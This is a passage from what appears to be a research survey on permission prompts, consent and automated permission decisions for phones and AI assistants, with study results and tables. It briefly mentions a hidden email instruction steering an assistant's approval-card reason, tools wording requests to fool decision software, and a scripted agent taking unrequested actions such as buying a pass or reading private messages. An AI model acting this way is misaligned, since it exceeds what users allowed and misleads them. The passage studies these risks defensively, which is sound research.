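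The design also does not cover what an app does with the data once it has access. Roesner and colleagues deliberately set that problem aside, noting that an app with access could already send the data over the network. If a user picks one letter for an assistant to read, the assistant can't read the others, but it could still send that letter elsewhere.

### Fixed limits and duties on providers

The rival remedy is to rely less on the user's answer and restrict what companies may do after a yes. Solove calls most consent to data use a fiction and thinks the law should treat it as "murky", good enough for a weak and limited licence but no more. Companies would then have four duties:

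- *Asking appropriately.* Riskier uses would need stronger forms of consent, and no company could get consent by trickery.
- *Respecting reasonable expectations.* A company couldn't start training models on users' data just by adding a line to its privacy notice.
- *Loyalty.* The company would have to put the user's interests before its own.
- *Avoiding unreasonable risk.* Consent wouldn't excuse an unreasonable risk of harm to the user or to society. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food, but they can't consent to buying tainted food.

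Solove even sees a danger in clearer consent, because a company that has documented it may feel entitled to do more with the data. Apple's three red "OK" buttons may well make users more careful, but they also give an agent's maker good evidence that the user knew what they were agreeing to.

Fixed limits work for people who never read a setting, and they can also protect Carol. The Data Protection Commission reports that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages that agents or similar tools could access, but have now committed not to. If the companies keep that commitment, people who write to an agent's user are protected from that use of their messages even if they don't know the agent exists.

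Restricting access regardless of consent takes some choices away from users. Solove (2013), in *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento*, a Spanish translation of the earlier article, admits that such paternalism would be easier to defend if most uses of data brought few benefits. Many uses have both benefits and drawbacks, and people can reasonably disagree about which are greater. For example, a user might be happy for a model to learn from their messages if it then wrote more in their style.

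Limits can also stop useful work. A ban on sending health information to outside services would block a thief, but also an assistant trying to book a dental appointment. The iPhone's limits on third-party assistants have a similar drawback, and a platform that sets such limits may also be restricting its competitors. Solove doubts that lawmakers could foresee and regulate every use of data without controlling people's lives far too closely.

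The duties are general, which avoids some of this but makes them vague. Nobody has used these assistants for long, so it is unclear what a user can reasonably expect of one, and advertising can change what users expect. A company could also claim that almost any use of a mailbox improves the service and is therefore loyal to the user.

Fixed limits, which apply whatever the user agrees to, are easiest to defend when a use of data benefits the user little or when other people bear the risk, as with training on private messages. Relying on consent is easier to defend when the benefit and the risk are mostly the user's own and people want different things, as with an assistant that reads their calendar. Access to a mailbox requires both approaches, because users can decide whether an assistant may search their messages for an appointment, but their consent shouldn't determine what the company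 may do with messages about other people.

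## Experiments and field studies on phone permissions

Most of the evidence on how well people make permission decisions comes from research on phones, which began around 2011. AI assistants use two ways of asking for permission that were borrowed from phones. A connector's consent screen lists everything at the start, as Android once did when someone installed an app. An approval card appears in the middle of a task, like a runtime prompt on a phone.

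Nearly all the studies concern Android, because iPhones don't let a researcher's app see which permissions other apps have. The results also age, since Google has changed the system several times:

| Android version | Released | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2015 | Apps ask when they first need the data, no longer at installation |
| 10 | 2019 | Users can limit location access to when the app is in use |
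| 11 | 2020 | Users can grant location, camera and microphone access once, and Android removes permissions from unused apps |
| 12 | 2021 | Android adds camera and microphone indicators and the Privacy Dashboard |
| 13 | 2022 | Users can pick single photos to share with an app |

### Lists shown at installation

Before 2015, an Android user who installed an app saw a list of permissions and could either accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested these lists in two ways in *Android Permissions*. In September 2011, they surveyed 308 users in the US and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside apps. A month later, they watched 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions or security beforehand.

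In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, four of 24 people (17%) did so. Ten others knew the list existed but didn't look at it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. Four out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the figure is more believable because what people did under observation matched what others reported in the survey.

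Felt and colleagues also report that only 3% of survey respondents fully understood the permissions, with eight of 302 correctly answering all three of their multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. An answer counted as right only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard 21% of answers were right, but 53% contained at least one correct option. Most people therefore had some idea of what a permission meant but were wrong about its limits. For example, 38% of those who saw one question about "Read SMS or MMS" thought the permission also covered email.

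People did little better with an app they knew. When the laboratory participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, an average of 39% of their explanations were correct. Only nine of the 25 could say whether the app was able to send text messages, which is no better than guessing. Felt and colleagues think this is because people can't tell what an app is unable to do without knowing which other permissions exist, and Android had 134. Gmail's scopes pose the same problem, because a user can be sure that "View your email messages and settings" excludes sending only if they know that Google has a separate scope for sending.

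Five of the 25 people described an app they had refused because of its permissions. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones, so refusing an app doesn't prove that someone understands its permissions either.

An undated study from the same period, *Exploring Notice and Choice*, is closer to the case of an AI assistant connected to a user's email. Johnson, Riva and colleagues surveyed 1,316 US smartphone owners about three fictitious apps, one of which, BillKeeper, needed constant access to the user's email. About 85% of respondents knew that BillKeeper would receive the subject, text, sender and recipients of each message, and 88% knew it could learn where they had financial accounts.

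Respondents knew much less about how an app would behave afterwards. About half mistakenly thought an app could collect data only while it was running, and around a third that it wouldn't share the data with advertisers. About a third of those asked about BillKeeper wrongly expected an icon to appear whenever it read their mail. People who believed that an app could collect data only while they were using it were more willing to install it.

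### Prompts at the moment of use

Runtime prompts were meant to help by tying each request to what the user was doing. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), a study by Google and Hasselt University, followed 157 US users for six weeks. Participants used their own phones and apps, and a study app showed them a survey about their reasons immediately after they granted or denied a permission. The researchers didn't mention privacy until the end.

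Participants denied 16% of requests, and about half of them denied at least one. They could give several reasons for each decision:

| Reasons for granting | Share of grants | Reasons for denying | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want a feature that needs it | 68% | The app shouldn't need it | 41% |
| I trust the developer | 32% | The app will still work without it | 40% |
| The app won't work otherwise | 24% | I can always grant it later | 40% |
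| I wanted the screen to go away | 10% | I wanted the screen to go away | 13% |

Most of these reasons concern what the app is for, which suggests that participants thought more about their choices than the people Felt and colleagues studied in 2011. However, participants chose their reasons from a ready-made list, so someone who tapped "Allow" without thinking may have ticked one that sounded sensible.

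In a study by Bonné and colleagues, people said they minded in 10% of cases when asked right after granting a permission. At the end of the study, the researchers asked them how comfortable they would be with a particular app having particular data, without revealing that the app already had access. In 29% of cases the answer was "not at all comfortable". This suggests that some people hadn't realised what they were granting. It doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the later question was more concrete (about photos, for instance, rather than storage) and also covered permissions from before the study.

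Cao, Xia and colleagues repeated much of this work in 2019 and 2020 with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions (*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, 2021). Over 30 days, participants made about 36,000 decisions and denied 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in the earlier study. The three most common reasons for granting were also the same, as were two of the three for denying. The remaining reason for denying was that people didn't use the feature that needed the permission. Denial rates varied widely, from 12% in the US to 33% in Hong Kong. Both studies may have attracted unusually trusting people, since participants had to give the study app accessibility access, and in the larger study more people dropped out than finished.

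Cao and colleagues also asked participants whether they had expected each request. Participants denied 12% of the requests they expected and 27% of those they didn't. They were poor at predicting requests when they installed an app, and most of the requests they predicted never came. But among requests for which the researchers had participants' expectations both at installation and when the request appeared, a quarter were unexpected at first and expected later. Participants had apparently learned from using the app what it might need, which supports asking for permission at the moment of use.

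Many people also wanted to grant less than the prompt offered. After 24% of grants, participants said they would have preferred a temporary one. About 11% of participants had Android 10, which let them restrict location access to when the app was in use, and they chose that option for two-thirds of their location grants. Android 11 then added one-time grants. These results are encouraging for assistants because they show that ordinary users choose narrower access when it takes one tap. They are weak evidence about choices that take several steps through the settings.

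### What people think a prompt covers

For *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed people real permission prompts and asked what an app could do after they agreed. In surveys run from April 2019 to May 2020, 6.1% of 359 Android and iPhone users answered all four of their questions fully correctly. The 2011 test, on which 3% did so, was just as strict but asked different questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that understanding had improved.

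More than 60% of respondents thought at least one permission allowed something it didn't. For example, 37% of those asked about the camera permission believed it let an app look at existing pictures. Some respondents also underestimated a permission because the prompt left something out. On Android, allowing an app to make and manage phone calls also gave it the phone's unique ID, which companies can use to track people, and 76% of respondents didn't know this.

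Better wording seems to help people understand permissions. Since 2017, the iPhone's location prompt had offered access "only while in use" as an alternative to constant access. About 83% of iPhone respondents understood that constant access included times when the app was in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which only 17% of people knew what background apps could do. The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but seeing the "only while in use" option probably helps people understand what constant access means.

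Shen and colleagues found that some users also misunderstood when apps would ask for permission. For compatibility, apps written for older versions of Android still received all their permissions at installation, even on newer phones. When they showed 180 Android users the notice for such an app, 38.3% wrongly expected it to ask again later. In mid-2018, 61.8% of 4,636 phones had at least one of these apps, although the phones' owners had all installed a permission checker and may not be typical.

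That gap has since narrowed considerably. From November 2019, Google's app store required new apps and updates to support a recent version of Android, and Android 10 had older apps show their permissions when first opened. The 38.3% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of risk on phones. The mistake could easily recur, because it came from learning when most apps ask for permission and assuming that every app worked the same way. Someone used to approving each calendar entry from one assistant could expect the same of another that adds entries without asking.

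### Timing and background use

An app can use a permission long after the user grants it, and often for a different purpose. In *User Comfort with Android Background Resource Accesses in Different Contexts*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters to people. They showed 2,198 participants pictures of a woman using a fictitious dating or ride-sharing app, with a diagram of when the app accessed her location, contacts or text messages, and usually why. Each person saw only one of 52 versions.

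The reason given for using the data made a large difference to participants' comfort. When the app's maker used the data itself, 43% were comfortable, compared with 25% when the data went to an advertising or analytics company. When no reason was given, 33% were comfortable, and people tended to assume that the app was personalising its service. Whether the data left the phone hardly mattered, as long as only the app's maker used it.

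Timing also affected comfort, which was highest when the app took the data right after the user pressed a related button and lowest when the app was off the screen. In the off-screen versions, the odds of a higher comfort rating were about a third of those for the button press. Participants risked none of their own data, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages.

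A prompt at first use doesn't prepare people for background access. According to *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, seeing an app use data after a button press didn't lead people to expect it to use the same data later in the background. Bonné and colleagues describe a 2015 study that recorded data access on 36 people's phones for a week and then showed them examples. The participants would have blocked about a third of the access. An assistant that checks email every morning works almost entirely off-screen, which Votipka and colleagues found was least acceptable to users, though a user who set up the schedule would at least expect it.

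### Explanations from developers

Apps can also give a reason when they ask. In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people tried mock-ups of 30 apps. Each app had four versions, which asked for permission either at launch or when the app needed the data, with or without a sentence explaining why. People agreed to 74% of requests made at launch without an explanation, and to 92% of those made when the app needed the data and explained why. The explanation had a larger effect than the timing.

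Participants who saw an explanation also felt better informed, especially if the request came at launch. But when the researchers asked them to recall the explanation, only 49% of the answers were correct, and 45% were unrelated to it. Elbitar and colleagues measured how clear the request's purpose seemed to people, but didn't test whether they understood what the app could do with the data.

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern on people's own phones, where participants denied 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without. This comparison has a serious weakness because it omits refusals made before the system's prompt appears. Some apps show the explanation in their own window with a "Not now" button, and users who tap it never reach the prompt. Cao and colleagues identified 540 such refusals but left them out of the denial rate, which is based on about 1,800 explanations.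 Counting them could easily eliminate the difference, although some may have come from people who later agreed. The experiment by Elbitar and colleagues is better evidence that explanations lead people to agree.

In another of Shen and colleagues' surveys, 1,200 people decided whether to give three imaginary apps access to certain data. In five of six comparisons, people who correctly understood the permission granted it less often than people who didn't, and three of the differences were statistically significant. Among Android users, 74% of those who understood the location permission granted it to an energy company's app, compared with 83% of those who didn't. If understanding a permission makes people less likely to grant it, but explanations make them more likely to, the explanations may be working mainly as persuasion.

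Users may also trust these explanations for the wrong reason. On an iPhone, the developer's sentence appears inside the system's window, and 54.7% of the iPhone users in Shen and colleagues' survey didn't know that the developer had written it. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which fewer than a quarter gave explanations, and a significant share of those explanations were incorrect. The explanations in the mock-ups were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a false one. If an assistant's model writes the reason on an approval card, an instruction hidden in an email could also influence that reason.

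Facts from the operating system may be more useful. Shen and colleagues added information to their prompts, such as the app's ratings or whether it would use the data in the background. Unfavourable messages changed more decisions than favourable ones. People found the information about background use most helpful and the information about how many other users had agreed least helpful.

### Habituation

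*Habituation*, a weakening response to something that happens repeatedly, is one likely cause of prompt fatigue. The phone studies show signs of it. In Felt and colleagues' laboratory study, three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but didn't look at it said they used to. One participant had stopped worrying about location because so many apps asked for it. Bonné and colleagues suggest that habituation may also explain why people denied location requests less often than microphone requests, and they cite a study of pop-up dialogs that found such an effect.

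All this evidence is indirect. US participants in Cao and colleagues' study denied 8.5% of location requests, down from 15% in the 2017 study. Habituation would explain the drop, but people may also have learned that most apps have a good reason to ask, or welcomed the option to limit access to when the app is in use. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to show people the same prompt many times, then change it so that an attentive person would notice and deny the request.

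The people in the phone studies also saw few prompts. Bonné and colleagues recorded about 17 permission decisions per person in six weeks, and Cao and colleagues about 21 in 30 days. An agent that asks before every step can easily exceed that in a day. A denial rate of 16% at less than one prompt a day doesn't show how many requests people would refuse at 80 a day. If habituation works as most researchers think, they would read a smaller share of the prompts.

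### Consent screens for online accounts

This literature contains less evidence on OAuth screens. Felt and colleagues describe a survey of Facebook users who had to pass a permission dialog before taking part. Only a minority said they had noticed the dialog. However, the participants knew that a privacy researcher had made the survey app, so they may have been less wary than usual.

Prange and colleagues cite research on Google's system for signing in to other companies' services. It found that people worried about giving outside apps their personal information but were less concerned about access to their calendars, email or cloud storage. Most users have more reason to worry about email access, since a mailbox usually contains far more personal information than a profile does. The research fits other work that Prange and colleagues mention, in which people underestimated the risk of access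 to their email.

Neither the Facebook survey nor the research on Google sign-in is a controlled test of whether people understand a scope. Such a test could show participants Google's real screen for `gmail.readonly` and ask which messages the app can read, whether it can send any and when its access ends. The BillKeeper answers suggest that people would do well on the question about reading messages. They would probably do worse on when access ends, because the screen gives no end date and people in that survey already had trouble understanding when an app could collect data.

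### What carries over to assistants

Some of these findings concern how people read a short request while busy with something else, and they probably apply beyond phones. People guess what a permission covers from its name, and often overestimate or underestimate it. They agree more readily when someone gives them a reason, and many choose a narrower option if the prompt includes one.

In interviews and surveys for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023), most users thought that granting a permission was their own choice and responsibility, and many developers agreed. Yet some of the developers had requested several permissions because they were confused about what each one covered. Users who blame themselves for granting too much access may therefore be taking the blame for a developer's mistake. The same could happen with an AI assistant whose developer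 requests more permissions than it needs.

Phone permissions cover a few fixed resources, which is their biggest difference from permissions for an assistant. Android has about a dozen groups, such as the camera, contacts and location, and people have had years to learn roughly what they mean. People often denied a permission because they thought the app shouldn't need it. This is a good test for a torch app that requests someone's contacts, but it rarely gives a clear answer for an assistant, which could plausibly need almost anything. A request to read mail seems reasonable when the task is to find a dentist appointment. Phone users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they didn't expect, but an assistant's requests may seldom be unexpected enough to provoke that caution.

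Refusing a request also tends to be less disruptive on a phone. Participants often denied a permission because the app would still work or because they could grant it later, so they risked little by trying. An assistant that can't open the mailbox may have to abandon the task. Mistaken approvals can also be harder to undo with an assistant. Phone permissions mostly cover access to data or a sensor, which the user can switch off again, but an assistant's approval card may cover a payment or a message to a colleague, which the user often can't take back. The phone studies didn't test how carefully people read prompts for actions they can't undo.

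## Studies of what people let assistants use, and of software that decides for them

Two studies from 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, tested permissions for assistants directly, using imaginary voice assistants that listened all the time.

### Assistants that listen

Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, recruited 23 pairs, mostly couples and relatives. Each pair talked over a video call about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a holiday, while a simulated assistant listened and put useful information on a shared screen. A researcher ran the searches by hand, so the information arrived 5 to 25 seconds late. Apps had to ask permission before sending anything over the internet. The weather app, for example, would ask whether it could share the word "Hawaii".

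The pairs tried three kinds of permission. In the first, apps asked every time. In the second, the prompt also offered "always allow" and "always deny" for one app and one type of information, such as dates. In the third, the assistant asked once or twice per app and had then supposedly learned the pair's preferences, though the researchers only simulated this learning.

All participants found the constant questions annoying. A slight majority preferred learning over rules, and nearly half were confused by the rules in some way. Some couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just said.

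In each session, an app with no reason to listen, such as one for bedtime stories, requested access to the last thing the pair had said. Participants allowed this in fewer than a quarter of cases. That is a good result, but a request from a bedtime story app is easy to spot in a conversation about flights, and it would be harder to notice an assistant asking for slightly more than it needs.

Participants usually refused the well-behaved apps because they didn't need the suggestion just then, and less often because they objected to sharing the data. A program that learns from refusals alone can't distinguish these reasons, so it may wrongly infer that a user objects to sharing data. For example, someone who declines directions to a familiar restaurant may be happy to share their location.

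In the other study, Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, tested whether better protection makes people install more apps. They built a mock store with 18 apps for an imaginary smart speaker and asked 214 people to install whatever they would use. The speaker came in three versions:

- Every app heard everything.
- Each app heard only speech on its own topic, such as travel.
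- Speech stayed on the device unless an app needed particular data to work.

Each participant saw two of the versions, one per round. In the first round, people installed 5.5 to 5.8 apps on average, whichever version they had. In the second, they installed 3.3 apps on the unprotected speaker and 4.7 or 5.2 on the protected ones. Apparently, the lack of protection deterred them only once they had something to compare it with. People choosing apps for a real assistant normally see just one version, like the participants in the first round.

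Only 29% of participants opened the permission details of any app, and the speaker's protections affected how many apps people installed mainly in this group. In the second round, those who had looked at the details installed 2.5 apps on the unprotected speaker and 5.7 on the one that kept speech on the device. Among the rest, the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Yet about 70% of those who saw both the unprotected speaker and a protected one said they preferred the protected one. Many people therefore wanted protection but didn't check for it.

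### What people would share with an agent

Wu and colleagues studied agents built on language models rather than listening speakers. They recruited 205 US adults online, discarded two for invalid answers, and asked the others to imagine training a future personal assistant. The study used requests to the assistant from eight areas of life. To write them, the researchers listed 21 tools and the data each one needs, had a language model draft requests that would use those tools, and removed redundant requests.

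Participants first answered five questions about which tools and data a request required. They then answered 20 permission questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once, after which they would be asked again. In five of the permission questions, the researchers had added data that the tool didn't need.

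| Area | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social life | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

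The area a task belongs to only roughly predicts whether people will choose to share. Within travel, people chose "always share" for 44% of calendar requests but 18% of requests involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch things like passport scans. For hospital bookings and the calendar in health tasks, the tools closest to the dentist example, they chose it about 54% of the time. For email at work, they chose it 28% of the time.

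By the researchers' standard, no participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the pieces. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. They were careful with some kinds of data, though, withholding a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time when the task supposedly needed them.

Wu and colleagues also compared what people shared with what they thought a task required. Participants shared about 78% of the unnecessary data that they wrongly believed was necessary. This is mostly a failure of understanding, since someone who thinks an airline needs their passport number has a good reason to provide it. But participants also shared about 38% of the data that they correctly judged to be unnecessary. Perhaps they saw no harm in it, or were in the habit of saying yes.

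The assistant's mistakes made some people more careful. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% on questions without the added data and 25.6% on questions with it.

One limit of these results is that the assistant was imaginary, so participants risked no data of their own and may have answered carelessly. Another is that Wu and colleagues asked about privacy at the start and warned in every permission question that the agent might collect too much, which may have made participants more cautious. With a real assistant and no warnings, people could well share more.

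The third limit is that the researchers decided what counted as necessary. People shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the researchers thought a task didn't need it. Sharing it does little harm, but it counts as over-sharing just as sharing a passport number would. Withholding data isn't always a mistake, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an invented name could sometimes stand in for a child's real one.

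### How a program predicts the answer

Wu and colleagues used these answers to build a program that makes permission decisions for the user. It combines the person's own past choices with those of similar people:

1. The researchers keep only the standing answers, treating "always share" as yes and "never share" as no. This leaves 7,563 decisions by 181 people.
2. One part of the program builds a network that links each person to the requests they have answered. It gives every person and every request a list of numbers and repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours in the network, so people who answer alike end up with similar lists.
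3. To predict an answer, it multiplies the person's numbers by the request's numbers and adds up the results. A high total means that this person would probably agree. The program keeps only its clearest predictions, which cover 35% of requests.
4. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then receives a description of the person (age, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy), their past decisions, and the clear predictions from step 3 as further examples.
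5. The model answers yes or no to the new request and states how confident it is.

To test the program, the researchers divided the questions into five parts and had it predict the answers to each part from the answers to the other four. It was right 85.1% of the time. When it decided to share something, the person had agreed to share it 92.8% of the time.

Participants had agreed to 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. The program's gain over that baseline is therefore about 16 percentage points. Without any past decisions to use, the program was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than approving everything, though it did refuse some unwanted requests. Decisions on one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

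Combining the two methods added little. The language model scored 84.4% without the similar users, and the similar users alone gave 83.3%.

Accuracy also varied widely across people and types of data. The program was right more than 90% of the time for about a third of the people, but it averaged 69.7% for the fifth whose decisions it predicted least accurately. It predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals correctly, but only 59% of those about payment details. It therefore did best with data that people mostly agree about and seldom mind sharing.

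### Twenty decisions a day

Suppose an assistant faces 20 such decisions a day, and its user would choose to share in 69% of them, as in the study. If the program makes every decision, it gets three wrong each day. In about two of these it withholds something the user would have shared, and in the other it shares something the user would have withheld. That is roughly 340 unwanted disclosures a year.

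Wu and colleagues also report that high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. The program would make about five of the 20 decisions a day and leave the other 15 to the user. It would make one mistake every three or four days, but it would reduce prompt fatigue only modestly because the user would still face about 5,400 questions a year.

Both calculations assume that people want their answers to apply every time. In the study, more than half of all answers were for one occasion only, and the researchers left these out when they built and tested the program. If a real user answered the same way, they would want the assistant to ask again about 11 of the 20 decisions. A program that made those decisions itself would override the user's wish to be asked, even if it guessed every answer correctly.

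### Predictions from less information

A new user has no past decisions for software to learn from. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried a quicker way to start, in which people describe their preferences in their own words. In the study, 307 smartphone users in the UK and the US answered four questions about how freely they share information and whom they trust, typically in about eight minutes. They then decided whether each of 14 popular Android apps could access the camera, contacts, location and three other resources.

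OpenAI's GPT-4o faced the same decisions as the participants. Its choices matched theirs 66.49% of the time without their descriptions of their own views, and 70.42% with them. The descriptions raised the match by up to 55 percentage points for some people and lowered it by up to 33 for others. They helped most when someone had firm views and acted on them, such as a participant who said they grant every permission an app requests. They lowered the match when they contradicted people's choices.

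Some participants looked up which permissions they had granted on their own phones, and they allowed only 77% of these in the study. A program that matched every answer in the study would therefore still have got some of their real choices wrong.

Refusing every request would have matched about 55% of the decisions in this study, so GPT-4o did about 15 points better than always giving the most common answer. Wu and colleagues' program beat that baseline in its own study by almost the same margin. Much of the gap between GPT-4o's 70% and that program's 85% comes from people's answers being more one-sided in Wu and colleagues' study.

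In *PrivacySim*, a harder test, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) took 1,000 people from five published studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, and asked nine language models to answer as each person would. They gave the models each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, details such as age, but no past decisions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 40.4%.

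| Study | What the program knew about the person | What it had to predict | Match | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Background, past decisions and similar people's decisions | Always share or never share | 85.1% | 69.3% by always agreeing |
| Groschupp and colleagues | A short description of preferences | Allow or deny | 70.4% | About 55% by always refusing |
| Flemings and Annavaram | Experience with AI and attitudes to privacy | Mostly one of four or five answers | 40.4% | 36.3% by the same model with no personal information |

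The 40.4% is better than it looks, because choosing among five answers is harder than choosing between two. The small gain from personal information is more discouraging. On average, information about people's stated attitudes alone helped less than information about their experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the *privacy paradox*, the common gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The models also did worst with people who used AI the most, who are presumably among the most likely to use an agent.

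Newer models may do better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others tested date from early 2026 or before. But larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference in the study, which suggests that the models were limited more by missing information about the people than by ability.

### Whether past choices are the right target

All of these scores count the person's own answer as correct, which is a doubtful standard if people share too much. A program that perfectly copied the participants in Wu and colleagues' study would share 38% of the data that they knew to be unnecessary.

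Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions about whether to grant access, along with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 cases, the participant's own earlier decision had differed from the model's. After reading the reasons, participants sided with the model in 49% of these cases, still disagreed in 42% and weren't sure in the rest. They sided with the model 60% of the time when they had allowed something it refused, but only 27% of the time when they had refused something it allowed.

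The 611 cases clearly shouldn't all be counted as the model's errors. But participants had just read an argument for the model's choice, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correct decisions from persuasively argued ones. A model that decides for users could also persuade them to accept its decisions.

The study also included six requests that had no apparent benefit for the user or were unrelated to what they were doing. Participants refused only 55% of these, while GPT-4o, which was supposed to imitate them based on their descriptions, refused 87%. Six requests are too few to establish a general rate.

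Telling a program a person's preferences can also make it less safe. When another model, Mistral Medium 3, received people's descriptions of their preferences, the share of these six requests that it granted against the person's own decision rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Groschupp and colleagues link such cases to people who had described themselves as very permissive.

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, keep past choices as the standard but limit what a program may infer from them. Their system, ARIEL, answers a new request only if an earlier decision logically implies the answer. For example, someone who gave a bank their full US Social Security number to open an account would presumably give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose.

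ARIEL first uses a language model to rank relevant items, such as kinds of data by sensitivity. The model then places the old and new requests in these rankings, and ARIEL applies fixed rules to determine whether the old decision settles the new request. If it doesn't, ARIEL asks the user. In tests on existing data about smart homes and education, ARIEL made up to 40.6% fewer errors in recognising requests that people would approve than a language model that decided directly from the same past decisions.

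This method lets people trace each automatic answer to a decision the user made, but it also preserves the user's mistakes. Even if the bank never needed the full number, ARIEL would treat the user's decision to share it as a reason to share part of it later.

An accuracy score also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. If a program wrongly refuses to give a dental practice the user's date of birth, the booking fails and the user will probably notice. If it wrongly sends the user's treatment plan to a travel company, the user may never find out and can't undo the disclosure.

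A program can allow for this difference by requiring more confidence to grant access than to refuse it. Groschupp and colleagues found a setting at which GPT-4o made 64% of the decisions and granted nothing that the person had refused. In 30% of the decisions it made, however, it refused something the person had allowed. The table shows what this setting and both versions of Wu and colleagues' program would produce over 20 decisions a day.

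| | Decisions made automatically | Questions left for the user | Unwanted grants | Unwanted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, every request | 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, high confidence only | 5.2 | 14.8 | 0.3 errors in total | (included at left) |
| Groschupp and colleagues, strict about granting | 12.9 | 7.1 | 0 | 3.8 |

The rows describe different kinds of request, so they can't show which program is better. The zero comes from the data the researchers used to compare settings, so it may not hold for new users. Even so, the strict setting seems wiser for anything sensitive, because a user can correct a refusal more easily than a disclosure.

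None of these tests included someone trying to fool the program that makes the decision. Groschupp and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, as do Flemings and colleagues in their work on ARIEL. In practice, a dishonest tool could word its request to resemble those the user usually approves.

### Approvals, automatic review and users' own rules

People could also reduce the number of questions they have to answer by writing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through one simulated day, from the morning's email to the end of an airport trip. The agent followed a script and had no access to real accounts.

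The day consisted of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had decided beforehand which actions needed approval. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

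| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that people prefer to be asked again, though people who put off a decision don't necessarily make it more carefully.

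It isn't clear why this group approved so much more. People who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive users. This explains part of the difference in approvals, but not the lower share of actions blocked, because that share includes everything "never" stopped. Participants may have felt already protected because they had set the rules, but Yan didn't test this.

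The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and automatic review wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some users would also be glad of an action they hadn't requested, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a prompt about that call approved it.

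Automatic review blocked almost as much as asking users to approve every action, with far fewer prompts. But the reviewing model's decision about each action was made once and applied to all participants, and it happened to send all seven unrequested actions to the user. If it had missed one, that action would have gone through for everyone. The result therefore shows how people respond to the prompts that a good reviewer passes on, but is little evidence of how often such reviewers fail.

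*Options, Not Clicks* came closer to everyday use by including a working agent. Its 16 participants each did nine tasks. In three tasks, they wrote a limit in their own words and then used the agent freely while separate software enforced the limit. The researchers recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and 13 of the 16 participants used AI agents at least weekly. The group was too small and too experienced to represent the people in Yan's study.

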